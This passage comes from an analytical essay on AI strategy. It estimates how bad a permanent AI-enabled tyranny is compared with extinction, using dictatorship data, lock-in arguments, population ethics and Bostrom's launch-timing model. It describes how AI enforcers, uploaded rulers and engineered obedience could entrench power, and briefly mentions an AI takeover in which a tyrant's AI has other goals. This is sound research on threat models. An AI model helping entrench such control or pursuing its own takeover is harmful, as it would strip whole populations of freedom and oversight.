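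The table gives rough ranges of *v* for a permanent tyranny. They are judgements based on the arguments above.

| *v* | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to nearly 1 | The ruler is generous and subjects' welfare is almost all that counts, or rulers with good advice come to want what is best |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | The ruler is probably generous and cruelty is rare and limited, but lost freedom and wasted resources count heavily |
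| 0 to 0.2 | The ruler is indifferent, or most of the value lies in distant resources that few rulers would use well |
| Below 0 | There is a real chance of a sadist or fanatic who could create victims on a vast scale |

Central is better at the highest values of *v*, and Several is better in the two lowest ranges. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 includes the break-even point. Nobody knows enough about rulers with absolute power to rule out any of these ranges. But *v* can be near 1 only if freedom and lost opportunities hardly matter or nearly all rulers turn out well, while it can be negative even if only a few rulers are bad, as long as they have enough victims.

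## How long a tyranny and its values would last

The ranges of *v* for tyranny apply only if the regime never ends. If it fell after three centuries and a free civilisation then lasted a million years, nearly all of the future would be free, and the tyranny would destroy far less value than extinction. So *v* also depends on how likely the regime is to end and on what it leaves behind.

### Why past dictatorships ended

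A dictator's death is dangerous for his regime. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, March 6, 2026*, distinguishes personalist regimes, where officials owe their power to a relationship with the ruler, from institutional ones, where power belongs to the office. Personalist regimes often collapse when the ruler dies or flees, partly because few such rulers want a clear successor, who might become a rival. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), likewise find that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated power in his own hands.

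While they are alive, dictators lose power when other people stop obeying them. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) traces how more than 1,900 regimes, democratic and autocratic, ended between 1789 and 2016. Coups were the most common cause, and changes guided by the people in power, such as turning a monarchy into a republic, were almost as common. Other regimes fell to uprisings or foreign armies. Breakdown was less likely in rich countries and during fast growth, so an economic boom driven by AI might by itself make a tyranny more stable.

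Regimes also tend to fall together. About 20% of them ended in 1848, many soon after the February revolution in France, compared with 1% to 5% in a typical year between 1880 and the First World War. The subjects of a world tyranny would have no revolution in a neighbouring country to copy.

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, has the best figures for dictatorships alone. It covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The average leader lasted about seven years, and the average regime about twice that. A monarchy had roughly a 2% chance of ending in any given year, and a military regime about 13%. If those rates stayed constant, a monarchy would have a 13% chance of lasting a century, while a military regime would have about a one-in-a-million chance.

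However, more than half of the dictatorships that broke down gave way to another autocracy, as when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979. So the yearly chance of a change to freedom was less than half the failure rate. The rates also depend on what counts as one regime. Geddes and colleagues treat the Iranian monarchy of 1925 to 1979 as a single regime, while Djuve and colleagues count a new one after the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and another after the coup of 1953.

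### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

Totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life, have so far been short-lived. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people live more normally after Mao. The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or just lucky. In extracts from his chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he argues that a regime lasts if it can solve the problem of succession.

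Caplan wrote on Econlib (2010) that the Soviet Union fell because it let half-hearted Communists such as Gorbachev take over, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. This is a guess about one country. A massacre in 1989 might have frightened the public into silence or split the army.

Caplan argues more generally that a totalitarian state needs successors who believe in it, so it has to shield them from outside ideas. But if it shuts out the rest of the world, it falls behind its freer rivals. He calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A world government would escape it because it would have no rivals. A regime would also escape it if some technology solved the succession problem. Caplan fears these two developments most.

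Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand, according to the passage he quotes on Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Both figures are much lower than nonplus's 23%, but a few people might control the future without totalitarian methods.

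### How AI could remove each weakness

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could preserve a set of values indefinitely. MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) with the example of a world power that wants to keep a constitution forever. The regime first builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Because the working AI systems keep learning and might drift from their original goals, the regime periodically reloads an original copy to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton,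 rather than the Supreme Court, what the US constitution means.

A tyrant could give AI soldiers a constitution with a single rule, to obey the tyrant, and those soldiers wouldn't stage a coup. The tyrant might never need a successor, because advanced medicine could stop ageing, or the tyrant could become a digital mind that doesn't age. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

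Revolt could also disappear. Most minds in such a future would probably be AI systems, and their makers could choose what the systems want. Parents or governments might eventually be able to choose what children want too. MacAskill therefore thinks the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would more likely support their ruler than secretly hate him. The regime would not need to watch its people if it knew they would never rebel.

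Rulers' beliefs could become just as rigid. If people learn to edit their own minds, a zealot might choose to make his faith immune to later evidence. Outside shocks would also become rarer. Better forecasting would prevent many blunders, and once a civilisation had invented nearly everything it could, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power. A world government would have no foreign enemies.

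The regime wouldn't need all of this on its first day. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. Suppose they have a 10% chance (an invented figure) of losing power in each of these periods. They would still have about a 17% chance of lasting a million years, because the periods keep getting longer. If the chance of failure also halved each time, they would have an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk instead stayed at 1% a year, about what it is in the first ten years of this example, they would have practically no chance of lasting a million years.

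### What could still end it

The most obvious danger to a perfectly obeyed ruler's regime is that the ruler will choose to end it. Dictators do sometimes give up power, but many have good reason not to. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of ousted personalist dictators were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Even when democracy followed, only 36% of the personalist dictators avoided all three. An AI that reliably protected a retired dictator would remove this reason for staying in power.

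Forethought also allows that a dictator might give up power or think hard about what is right, but expects less reflection from someone who never has to hear an opposing view. A ruler who could live forever would also have more to lose by leaving, but he would have much more time to change his mind. If he had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stepping down each year, he would rule for about 10,000 years on average. That would be terrible for his subjects, but it is only 1% of a million years. A permanent regime requires that chance to be almost exactly zero, which is why self-modification matters so much.

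The AI enforcers could fail too. Reloading an old copy would show whether the newer systems had changed, but it wouldn't settle what the constitution means in a situation its writers didn't foresee. Spare copies protect against fire and sabotage, but not against a flaw they all share. And a government made up of copies of Stalin might be less harmonious than MacAskill suggests. The copies would agree if Stalin wanted his ideas to win, but if each copy wanted to be in charge, they would be dangerous rivals to one another.

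Some of these failures would not lead to freedom. If the tyrant's AI turned out to have other goals, the result would be an AI takeover. If one copy of the tyrant overthrew another, the tyranny would continue under the new copy.

A regime that entrenched itself in only one country would still have foreign rivals, but they might not be able to overthrow it if new technology made defence much easier than attack. Past periods of defensive advantage have ended, as when better weapons overcame castles and trenches, but MacAskill thinks the advantage could become permanent between star systems. Rival states could also use shared AI enforcers to make a treaty binding forever, which might preserve their regimes.

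These doubts make it hard to be sure of lock-in, though they don't show that it is impossible. Even a modest doubt has a large effect on *v*.

### How duration changes *v*

Let a year of freedom be worth 1 and a year of tyranny *q*. Let *h* be the yearly chance that the tyranny ends in freedom, and *d* the yearly chance of extinction. For simplicity, *d* is the same under tyranny and freedom, although a tyranny may create extinction risks of its own.

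A free civilisation lasts 1/*d* years on average, so a free future is worth 1/*d*. A tyranny lasts 1/(*d* + *h*) years on average before either freedom or extinction ends it, and each of those years is worth *q*. The chance that it ends in freedom is *h*/(*d* + *h*), and a whole free future, worth 1/*d*, then follows. Adding the two parts and dividing by the value of a free future gives

*v* = (*qd* + *h*)/(*d* + *h*)

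If the tyranny can never end in freedom, *h* is 0 and *v* equals *q*. The ranges of *v* for a permanent tyranny are therefore ranges of *q*.

The table shows what happens if life under the tyranny is worth nothing (*q* = 0). The inputs are again invented.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Yearly chance of freedom | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 0.9999 |
| One in a million | 1%, but with a 10% chance that the tyranny never ends | about 0.9 |
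| One in a million | One in a million | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 0.91 |

In the first row, a century of worthless life comes before a million good years, so almost nothing is lost. In the last row, civilisation can expect only about a thousand years, so the century takes up a noticeable part of that time. Someone who cares only about people alive today would regard even an 80-year tyranny as practically permanent.

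The second row shows why *v* should be calculated for each case and then averaged. If the rates were averaged first, a 90% chance of a 1% rate and a 10% chance of a zero rate would become 0.9% a year, which would give a *v* of 0.9999 again. Nearly all of the expected loss comes from the one case in ten where the tyranny never ends.

Several is better than Central at *q* = 0 only if the yearly chance of freedom is less than about 0.7 times the yearly chance of extinction. If extinction has a one in a million chance each year, a tyranny would have to last more than about 580,000 years on average. The historical rates are thousands of times too high for that. But every dictator in the data was mortal and depended on human soldiers, so the data are a poor guide to a ruler with neither weakness. The probability that AI makes the regime permanent therefore matters most.

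### Only lasting regimes count

Central's 20% risk covers only tyrannies that last for centuries, and permanent regimes make up a larger share of those than of tyrannies in general. A 10% chance that a tyranny would be permanent therefore doesn't imply that *v* is at least 0.9.

Suppose a tyranny that seizes the world has a 10% chance of being permanent and otherwise has a 1% chance each year of ending in freedom. All of the permanent regimes and roughly one in seven of the others would last 200 years, or about 22% of the total. About 45% of these lasting regimes would be permanent, so with *q* = 0, *v* for an entrenched tyranny would be about 0.55. If "centuries" meant 300 years, only 14% of regimes would last that long, but 69% of those would be permanent, and *v* would be about 0.31.

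The choice between Central and Several does not depend on which cut-off defines entrenched tyranny, even though the two cut-offs give values of *v* on opposite sides of the break-even value of 0.417. A longer cut-off counts fewer tyrannies, which lowers the probability of entrenched tyranny, but the ones it counts are worse, so the total expected loss hardly changes. It would be a mistake to combine a probability that covers only lasting regimes with a *v* that covers every coup.

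### When the regime goes but its effects stay

The formula also assumes a full recovery, in which the free civilisation after the tyranny is as good as the one that would have existed without it. People can recover from some losses by rebuilding cities and parliaments, and a civilisation that starts exploring space a few centuries late may lose very little.

Other losses might be permanent. MacAskill thinks the survival of values matters much more than the survival of a particular ruler or regime. If a tyrant had designed the population to despise outsiders, or to want nothing but orders, people might freely vote for the same policies after he was gone. He might also have divided up other star systems. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's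 total energy output. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever reaches them first could keep them indefinitely, whatever happens later on Earth.

Let *r* be the value of a year after liberation compared with a year in a civilisation that was never under tyranny. The formula then becomes

*v* = (*qd* + *rh*)/(*d* + *h*)

With *h* at 1% and *d* at one in a million, *v* is almost exactly *r*. If the regime's values outlast it and make the rest of the future 20% worse, *v* is 0.8, even though the tyranny lasts only a century on average.

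The next table combines permanence with incomplete recovery. It shows how likely an entrenched tyranny must be to last forever for Several to be better than Central, assuming that any tyranny that ends is short compared with the whole future.

| Life under tyranny (*q*) | Threshold with full recovery (*r* = 1) | Threshold if the later future is 20% worse (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83% | 77% |
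| 0 | 58% | 48% |
| −1 | 29% | 21% |
| −10 | 5% | 4% |

Someone who thinks an indifferent ruler is typical (*q* near 0) and doubts that lock-in works should prefer Central. Several is the better choice for anyone who sees a serious chance of a sadist or fanatic ruling, even if permanence is fairly unlikely. Nobody has good evidence that the probability of permanence is above or below 58%, so it may be the least supported number in the comparison.

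### Freedom may not last either

It would be inconsistent to doubt that a tyranny can last while assuming that a free future will. Later events may cancel whatever difference we make now, and a longer future leaves more time for such events. The philosopher Christian Tarsney calls this the epistemic challenge to longtermism, which is the view that effects on the far future matter most.

Suppose that a tyranny is permanent once it arrives and that life under it is worth 0.3. If freedom were secure, *v* would be 0.3. Now suppose that a free civilisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of falling into the same tyranny, while the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 1 million. Freedom would last about a thousand years on average, and tyranny would fill most of the time that remained. Preventing tyranny today would mainly postpone it, and *v* would rise to about 0.998 because the free future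 would be much worse while the tyranny stayed the same.

This raises *v* only if life under the tyranny is better than nothing. At *q* = 0, *v* stays at 0, because the free future still has a thousand good years and the tyranny has none. If *q* were −0.1, the long tyranny would outweigh the good years before it. A "free" future would then be worse than extinction on average, and a scale that values it at 1 would no longer make sense.

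If tyranny and freedom keep replacing each other, it matters less over time which one came first, whereas extinction is permanent. This is the best argument for putting survival first. MacAskill calls it the "wash out" objection and replies that past instability is a poor guide to the future, since a roulette ball also bounces unpredictably before it settles in one slot. Death, rebellion, invention and war have kept societies changing, and AI could weaken all of them. He expects uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

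He also points out that people who believe in "wash out" can't easily make an exception for AI takeover. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation, so to prefer human control, they must think they can predict which civilisation would be better. If they can compare human and AI civilisations thousands of years ahead, it is hard to see why they can't compare a free society with a dictatorship.

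This reply is a strong answer to the claim that *only* extinction has lasting effects, but it doesn't establish that any particular effect will last. Forethought describes ways lock-in could happen, and the step from "possible" to "fairly likely" depends on forecasts of AGI and on the assumption that powerful people will keep wanting to hold power.

The same tools could also protect freedom. MacAskill suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, the American founders may turn out to have shaped the very distant future. A constitution that no usurper could overturn would lower the yearly risk of tyranny. It might also preserve any mistakes in it, as a literal reading of the US constitution of 1789 would have preserved slavery. Physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and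 younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, even a free society of immortals could stop improving.

### Tyranny can end and extinction cannot

The option-value argument is that people who survive under a tyranny can still put things right. This is obviously true in part, because extinction would leave no one to resist. The argument would favour Central.

In the formula, *h* already accounts for the chance of escape, so raising *v* because the tyranny might end would count the same benefit twice. The running example also counts a tyranny that falls after 80 years as a free future, so many of the cases that make raising *v* attractive are already included in Central's 75%.

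In the tyrannies that remain, only the ruler may be able to use the option. AI soldiers could stop discontented subjects from using it, and subjects whom the regime had designed to be content wouldn't want to. Extinction may not be quite final either, because another civilisation might take our place.

The argument is most persuasive for a regime's first years, before it reaches escape velocity, when some of its officials are still human and its enforcement is incomplete. But people outside the inner circle might not know that this period had ended, as in Greaves's example of secret lock-in. Safeguards that the rulers can't switch off would therefore have to be in place beforehand.

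Option value also applies to the choice of strategy, where it can instead favor starting with several projects. A government that does so can merge them later if the danger of extinction turns out to be greater than it thought, while breaking up a single project may require the consent of the people who run it. But a merger would come too late if one of the projects had already lost control of its AI.

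## What population ethics says about the comparison

Duration matters so much because most of the people who would live under a lasting tyranny have not been born yet. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares futures containing different people or different numbers of people, has no agreed view on how to count these future people, and the value of *v* depends on which view is used.

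Suppose a free future and a permanent tyranny would contain the same number of people, with lifetime welfare averaging 100 in the free future and 30 under the tyranny. These numbers are invented, and they include whatever freedom adds to a life. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a life below 0 is worse than no life at all.

### Totals and critical levels

The total view adds up everyone's welfare. Extinction adds no further lives and scores 0, so *v* is 30/100, or 0.3. This is below the break-even value of 0.417, so Several scores slightly higher than Central, 0.824 to 0.810. If welfare under the tyranny were −10, *v* would be −0.1 and Several would lead by 0.792 to 0.730.

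On the total view, the size of the population matters as much as its welfare. If the tyrant had twice as many subjects as there would have been free people, *v* would be 0.6 and Central would be better. If he had four times as many, *v* would be 1.2 and the tyranny would be better than freedom. Parfit called the general problem the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population with excellent lives, the total view ranks some much larger population higher, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

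A critical-level view avoids this by subtracting a threshold from each person's welfare before adding up the total. With a critical level of 40, each free person adds 60 and each of the tyrant's subjects takes away 10, so *v* is −10/60, or −1/6. The tyranny is then worse than extinction even though every life in it is worth living, and it gets worse as its population grows.

The subjects themselves, who are glad to be alive, would find this hard to accept. The view also implies, more strangely, that one billion people in torment can be a better outcome than ten billion subjects with tolerable lives. With a critical level of 40, ten billion subjects at 30 lower the total by 100 billion, while one billion people at −50 lower it by only 90 billion. Philosophers call this implication the Sadistic Conclusion. Lowering the critical level makes such cases rarer, but it also brings back the preference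 for huge populations with drab lives that the view was meant to avoid.

Someone unsure of the critical level may treat any level from 0 to 40 as possible. Then *v* is between −1/6 and 0.3, which is still enough to choose Several. If welfare under the tyranny were 50, *v* would be between about 0.17 and 0.5, and the choice would be unsettled.

### Averages and people long dead

The average view ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. It has to include past people to make this comparison, because a future with nobody in it has no average. Let *A* be the average welfare of everyone up to now. Extinction leaves the average at *A*, a free future pulls it towards 100, and a tyranny pulls it towards 30. If the two futures are equally populous, their size cancels out:

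*v* = (30 − *A*)/(100 − *A*)

This is the critical-level formula with the past average as the critical level. If *A* is 10, *v* is about 0.22. If *A* is 40, tyranny is again worse than extinction. If *A* is −20, because so many people in the past died young or in pain, *v* equals the break-even value. Someone who holds the average view would therefore need to know how well people lived in the past, for example in the Bronze Age, before choosing a strategy for AI. Parfit made a similar objection, that research on ancient Egypt should not affect whether to have a child.

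Variable-value views are a compromise in which each additional good life adds less value as the population grows. One version multiplies average welfare by a factor that rises with population towards a ceiling of 1. Suppose past people had an average welfare of 10 and the factor for the population so far is 0.5, while a vast future population would bring it close to 1. Extinction then has a value of 5, tyranny about 30 and freedom about 100, so *v* is (30 − 5)/(100 − 5), or about 0.26.

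The table shows *v* on each view for three levels of welfare under the tyranny, with a past average of 10 where it matters.

| View | Welfare −10 | Welfare 30 | Welfare 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Critical level of 40 | −0.83 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Variable-value | −0.16 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Several is better under every theory in the first two columns. The theories disagree only in the last column, where the subjects live half as well as free people would. There, only the critical-level view still favours Several.

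The views can differ more when the futures have different sizes. If the tyranny had half as many people at 30, *v* would fall to 0.15 on the total view but stay near 0.22 on the average view, as long as both futures had far more people than the past. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2023) cites a result by Tarsney and Thomas that narrows this gap. If enough people exist whom our choices cannot affect, average and variable-value views recommend what an additive view would, because each new life changes the average of a huge population by about the same tiny amount. Past humans may be too few for this, but inhabitants of other planets, if there are any, might be enough.

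### People who would never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The strictest version counts only people alive now. Extinction kills all of them, but the people who would have come later lose nothing, because they never exist.

Extinction is still an enormous disaster on this view. The forum post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction at the time of writing would have meant 7.6 billion premature deaths. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the far future.

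If we ignore future people, *v* depends heavily on when each disaster would start. If both would start at the same time and a year under tyranny is worth 30% of a free year, *v* is 0.3, the same as on the total view. But suppose the average living person has 40 years left, and AI would either kill everyone at once or support a tyranny that took 20 years to become oppressive. Under the tyranny, that person would have 20 free years and 20 years worth 30% as much, so *v* would be 0.65 and Central would be better. On the total view, 20 free years at the start of a very long tyranny would hardly change *v*.

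The strict view also has implications for the tyranny's later subjects. A tyranny would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations none of its subjects would have existed in a free future. If today's governments had chosen a strategy that avoided the tyranny, a woman born 200 years into it would never have existed. So if her life is worth living, their choice did not make her worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

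A woman born under the tyranny can complain about the tyrant, who could free her tomorrow without changing whether she exists. It is much harder to say what complaint she has against the government that risked tyranny 200 years earlier, because she might never have been born if it had chosen differently. If she has none, centuries of oppression have no bearing on the choice between Central and Several. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the strict view.

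A natural repair is to say that if the same number of people will exist either way, the outcome in which they are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. Creating additional people remains neutral. Suppose 8 billion people are alive now and 80 billion would live later, with welfare of 100 each under freedom and 30 each under tyranny, while extinction leaves the living with 0. In billions of units of welfare, replacing freedom with tyranny loses 88 × 70 = 6,160, and replacing it with extinction loses 8 × 100 = 800. Tyranny looks almost eight times as bad. But when the two are compared directly, tyranny is better than extinction by 8 × 30 = 240, because the living are better off and the later lives are neutral.

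These three comparisons don't fit on one scale. If freedom is 800 better than extinction and tyranny is 240 better than extinction, freedom should be 560 better than tyranny, not 6,160. A view like this has no single *v*, so it has no exchange rate. It can compare pairs of outcomes, but it needs a further rule to choose between gambles over all three.

### Miserable lives

Most people think that the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to create it, but few think that the happiness it would enjoy is a reason to create it. Philosophers call this view the asymmetry. It implies that miserable future lives count against a choice, while happy ones do not count in its favor.

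If welfare under the tyranny is 30, the tyrant's future subjects don't count, and the result is the same as on the strict view. If it is −10, they all count against the tyranny. With 8 billion people alive now and 80 billion living later, the tyranny scores −880 and freedom 800, so *v* is −1.1. With 800 billion later subjects, *v* is −10.1. Because *v* falls without limit as the population grows, even a small chance of a vast, miserable tyranny can make Several the better choice.

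The same reasoning could also count against the free future, which would contain some miserable people. If one person in a thousand had a life at −10 and the happy lives counted for nothing, a free future of more than 80 trillion people would be worse than extinction. Defenders of the asymmetry can reply that happy lives may offset miserable ones even if they give us no reason to create anyone. That would stop a mostly happy civilisation from counting as worse than extinction, but not a tyranny in which everyone is miserable.

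Suffering-focused views go further and also give suffering more weight than happiness within each life. Suppose a free life at 100 consists of 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while a life under tyranny at 30 consists of 60 units of happiness and 30 of suffering. If suffering counts double, the tyranny is worth 0, so *v* is 0. If it counts triple, *v* is about −0.38. If it counts 11 times as much as happiness, even the free future is worth 0, and at any higher weight extinction is the best of the three outcomes.

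At that extreme, the scale from 0 to 1 no longer works, but we can still compare the strategies. Central's expected suffering is 0.75 × 10 + 0.20 × 30 = 13.5 for each person who might have lived, and Several's is 10.4, so Several is better. This assumes an AI that killed everyone would not create suffering of its own. Ranking extinction above other futures doesn't justify causing it, because a ranking of outcomes leaves out the wrong of killing 8 billion people.

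### When to launch superintelligence

How long AI developers should wait depends heavily on whether future people count. The forum post *The standard case for delaying AI* describes the usual argument, which holds that the harm of delay to people now alive is negligible compared with the importance of preventing an existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates what would be best if only people now alive counted. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die anyway and superintelligence might cure ageing.

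The simplest version of the model compares launching now with never launching. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do today, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards was also twice as good.

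Waiting may be better than either option, because safety research lowers the risk. But people die in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk from launching today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

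or no time at all if this comes out negative. The table gives Bostrom's results when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People value each later year 3% less | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
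| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The best wait before launch is shorter when research reduces the risk very quickly, and often also when research is so slow that waiting achieves little. Giving priority to the worst off also favours an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

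A more detailed version assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, and slows again after they solve the easier problems. In many cases, the best plan is then to develop the technology quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Letting safety tests determine the length of the pause is better still.

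The short waits depend heavily on the model's simplified death rate, a constant 2.5% a year, chosen to match 40 years of remaining life. But the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people's deaths are decades away. The 0.8% rate is better for judging a short delay, because the harm of such a delay is the number of people who die during it. With that rate in the formula, the best wait at an initial risk of 20% rises from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less once we allow for today's population getting older.

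The model also leaves out tyranny. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cousin_it objects that AI could leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, which might be worse than death. Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of producing a tyranny in which people live for 1,400 years, each as bad as a free year is good (invented figures). The highest acceptable risk of extinction then falls from 97% to 57%. If a milder tyrant kept the medicine for himself, and his subjects got only their ordinary 40 years at 30% of the value of free ones, *v* for people now alive would be less than 0.01.

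Bostrom discusses tyranny as a possible side effect of pausing. Enforcing a pause could require a control apparatus that makes the future more totalitarian, and exempting national security could move AI into the military, where the risk of a coup might be higher. These dangers are part of why he draws no policy conclusions from the model.

Other critics reject the model's ethics. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that a count of healthy life-years leaves out ordinary people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people also want their ageing parents to live, which favours launching sooner, but he conceded that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis. Another commenter, habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance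 of immortality.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also faults Bostrom for ignoring consent. Bostrom claims only that the person-affecting view may be part of a more plausible view, not that it is correct. But the critics have a point about how he presents it, because he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" in his conclusion without adding that this depends on the person-affecting view.

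### Whether extinction stands out

Alexandrie and Eden, by contrast, accept for the sake of argument that every future life counts equally, and ask whether preventing extinction should then come before everything else. The usual argument for this is that humanity would recover from any smaller catastrophe, so only extinction affects the distant future. But recovery depends on how many children the survivors have.

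They measure this with a *long-term value ratio*, the percentage of all current and future lives lost to a catastrophe divided by the percentage of current lives lost. In an extinction, both percentages are 100, so the ratio is 1. A plague that kills half of humanity has a ratio close to 0 if the population soon recovers, and 1 if the population stays half as large for good. The table shows what three standard models of fertility imply for a catastrophe that kills people but leaves land and factories intact.

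| Model | What happens after many people die | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Families stay the same size, so the population never catches up | 1 |
| Malthusian | Survivors have more natural resources each and can afford more children until the population recovers | Below 1 |
| Barro-Becker | Survivors are richer, but higher wages also make time spent on children more costly | Above 1 if more than about 13% die |

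Only the Malthusian model supports the usual argument, and economists broadly consider that model irrelevant to modern families, who have had fewer children as they have grown richer. The model could apply again if AI-driven growth eventually ran into limits on energy or land. A catastrophe that destroyed people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion would leave the survivors as rich as before. In all three models, the population would then stay permanently smaller.

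A ratio of 1 means that preventing the deaths of half of humanity is as good value for money as preventing the deaths of everyone, assuming governments care only about current lives and have already spent their budgets sensibly by that standard. It doesn't mean that the two outcomes are equally bad. The forum post *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, which discusses the later book version of the paper, objects that real spending can't be divided up this way. Money for pandemic preparedness, for instance, makes mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks all less likely. Alexandrie and Eden also urge caution about their estimates, since future technology might allow very different ways of reproducing.

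This framework makes tyranny look badly neglected. Suppose a regime killed 1% of people on its way to power and then kept the population at half of what it would have been (invented figures). Its ratio would be about 50, because a government that counted only current lives would count almost none of the loss. The ratio helps show where an extra dollar does the most good, but it can't replace *v* in the choice between Central and Several, where the changes in both risks are already known. If people under the regime lived as well as free people, *v* on the total view would be 0.5, and Central would be slightly better.

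### Uncertainty between theories

Few people are certain of any of these theories. One response is to act on the theory that seems most likely, but this ignores how much is at stake if another theory is true. Another is to average *v* across the theories, weighting each by its credibility. Someone who gives 60% to the strict person-affecting view, with its *v* of 0.65, and 40% to the total view, with its *v* of 0.3, gets an average of 0.51 and chooses Central.

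In this average, the gap between extinction and freedom is equally large on both theories. If a unit of welfare is instead worth the same on both, the gap is over a million times as large on the total view, because perhaps 10<sup>16</sup> future lives count on that view and only 8 billion lives count on the person-affecting view. The average *v* is then almost exactly 0.3, and Several is better. It would still be about 0.3 if the person were 99.9% sure of the person-affecting view.

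Large-scale theories outweigh the rest in this way, and the total view can itself be outweighed by a theory that counts something more numerous, such as digital minds, or that gives suffering overwhelming importance. The decision then depends on the theory with the highest stakes that the person can't quite rule out. This is the problem of fanaticism again, with a small degree of belief in a theory in place of a small chance of an outcome.

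Giving every theory the same range of values prevents swamping, but it ignores that some theories imply more is at stake. That may be fair if the theories have no common unit. The person-affecting view ranks outcomes for living people, and that ranking doesn't determine how one of its units compares with a unit on the total view. But the result depends on which range the method equalises. If it equalises the gap between Central and Several, the method becomes a vote weighted by credibility, and the 60% theory wins even if the choice matters very little on that theory.

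A *moral parliament* replaces averaging with bargaining. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its credibility, and they negotiate a policy. Delegates for the total view might agree to more research on ageing in return for concessions elsewhere. Larger stakes don't give a theory more delegates, but the outcome depends on bargaining rules that nobody has settled. When Bostrom suggested in the LessWrong discussion that the person-affecting view might be one caucus in such a parliament, a reader replied that one faction seemed to have taken over his.

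Even someone who was sure of the total view would still have to get from which option is best to which one we ought to choose. Mogensen asks in *Staking Our Future* whether the far future could determine the first without determining the second. The gap may be especially wide for governments. Shulman and Thornley point out that one prominent longtermist argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices, and they conclude that democratic governments cannot use this argument to guide their policy on catastrophes.

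## Risk aversion and unknown probabilities

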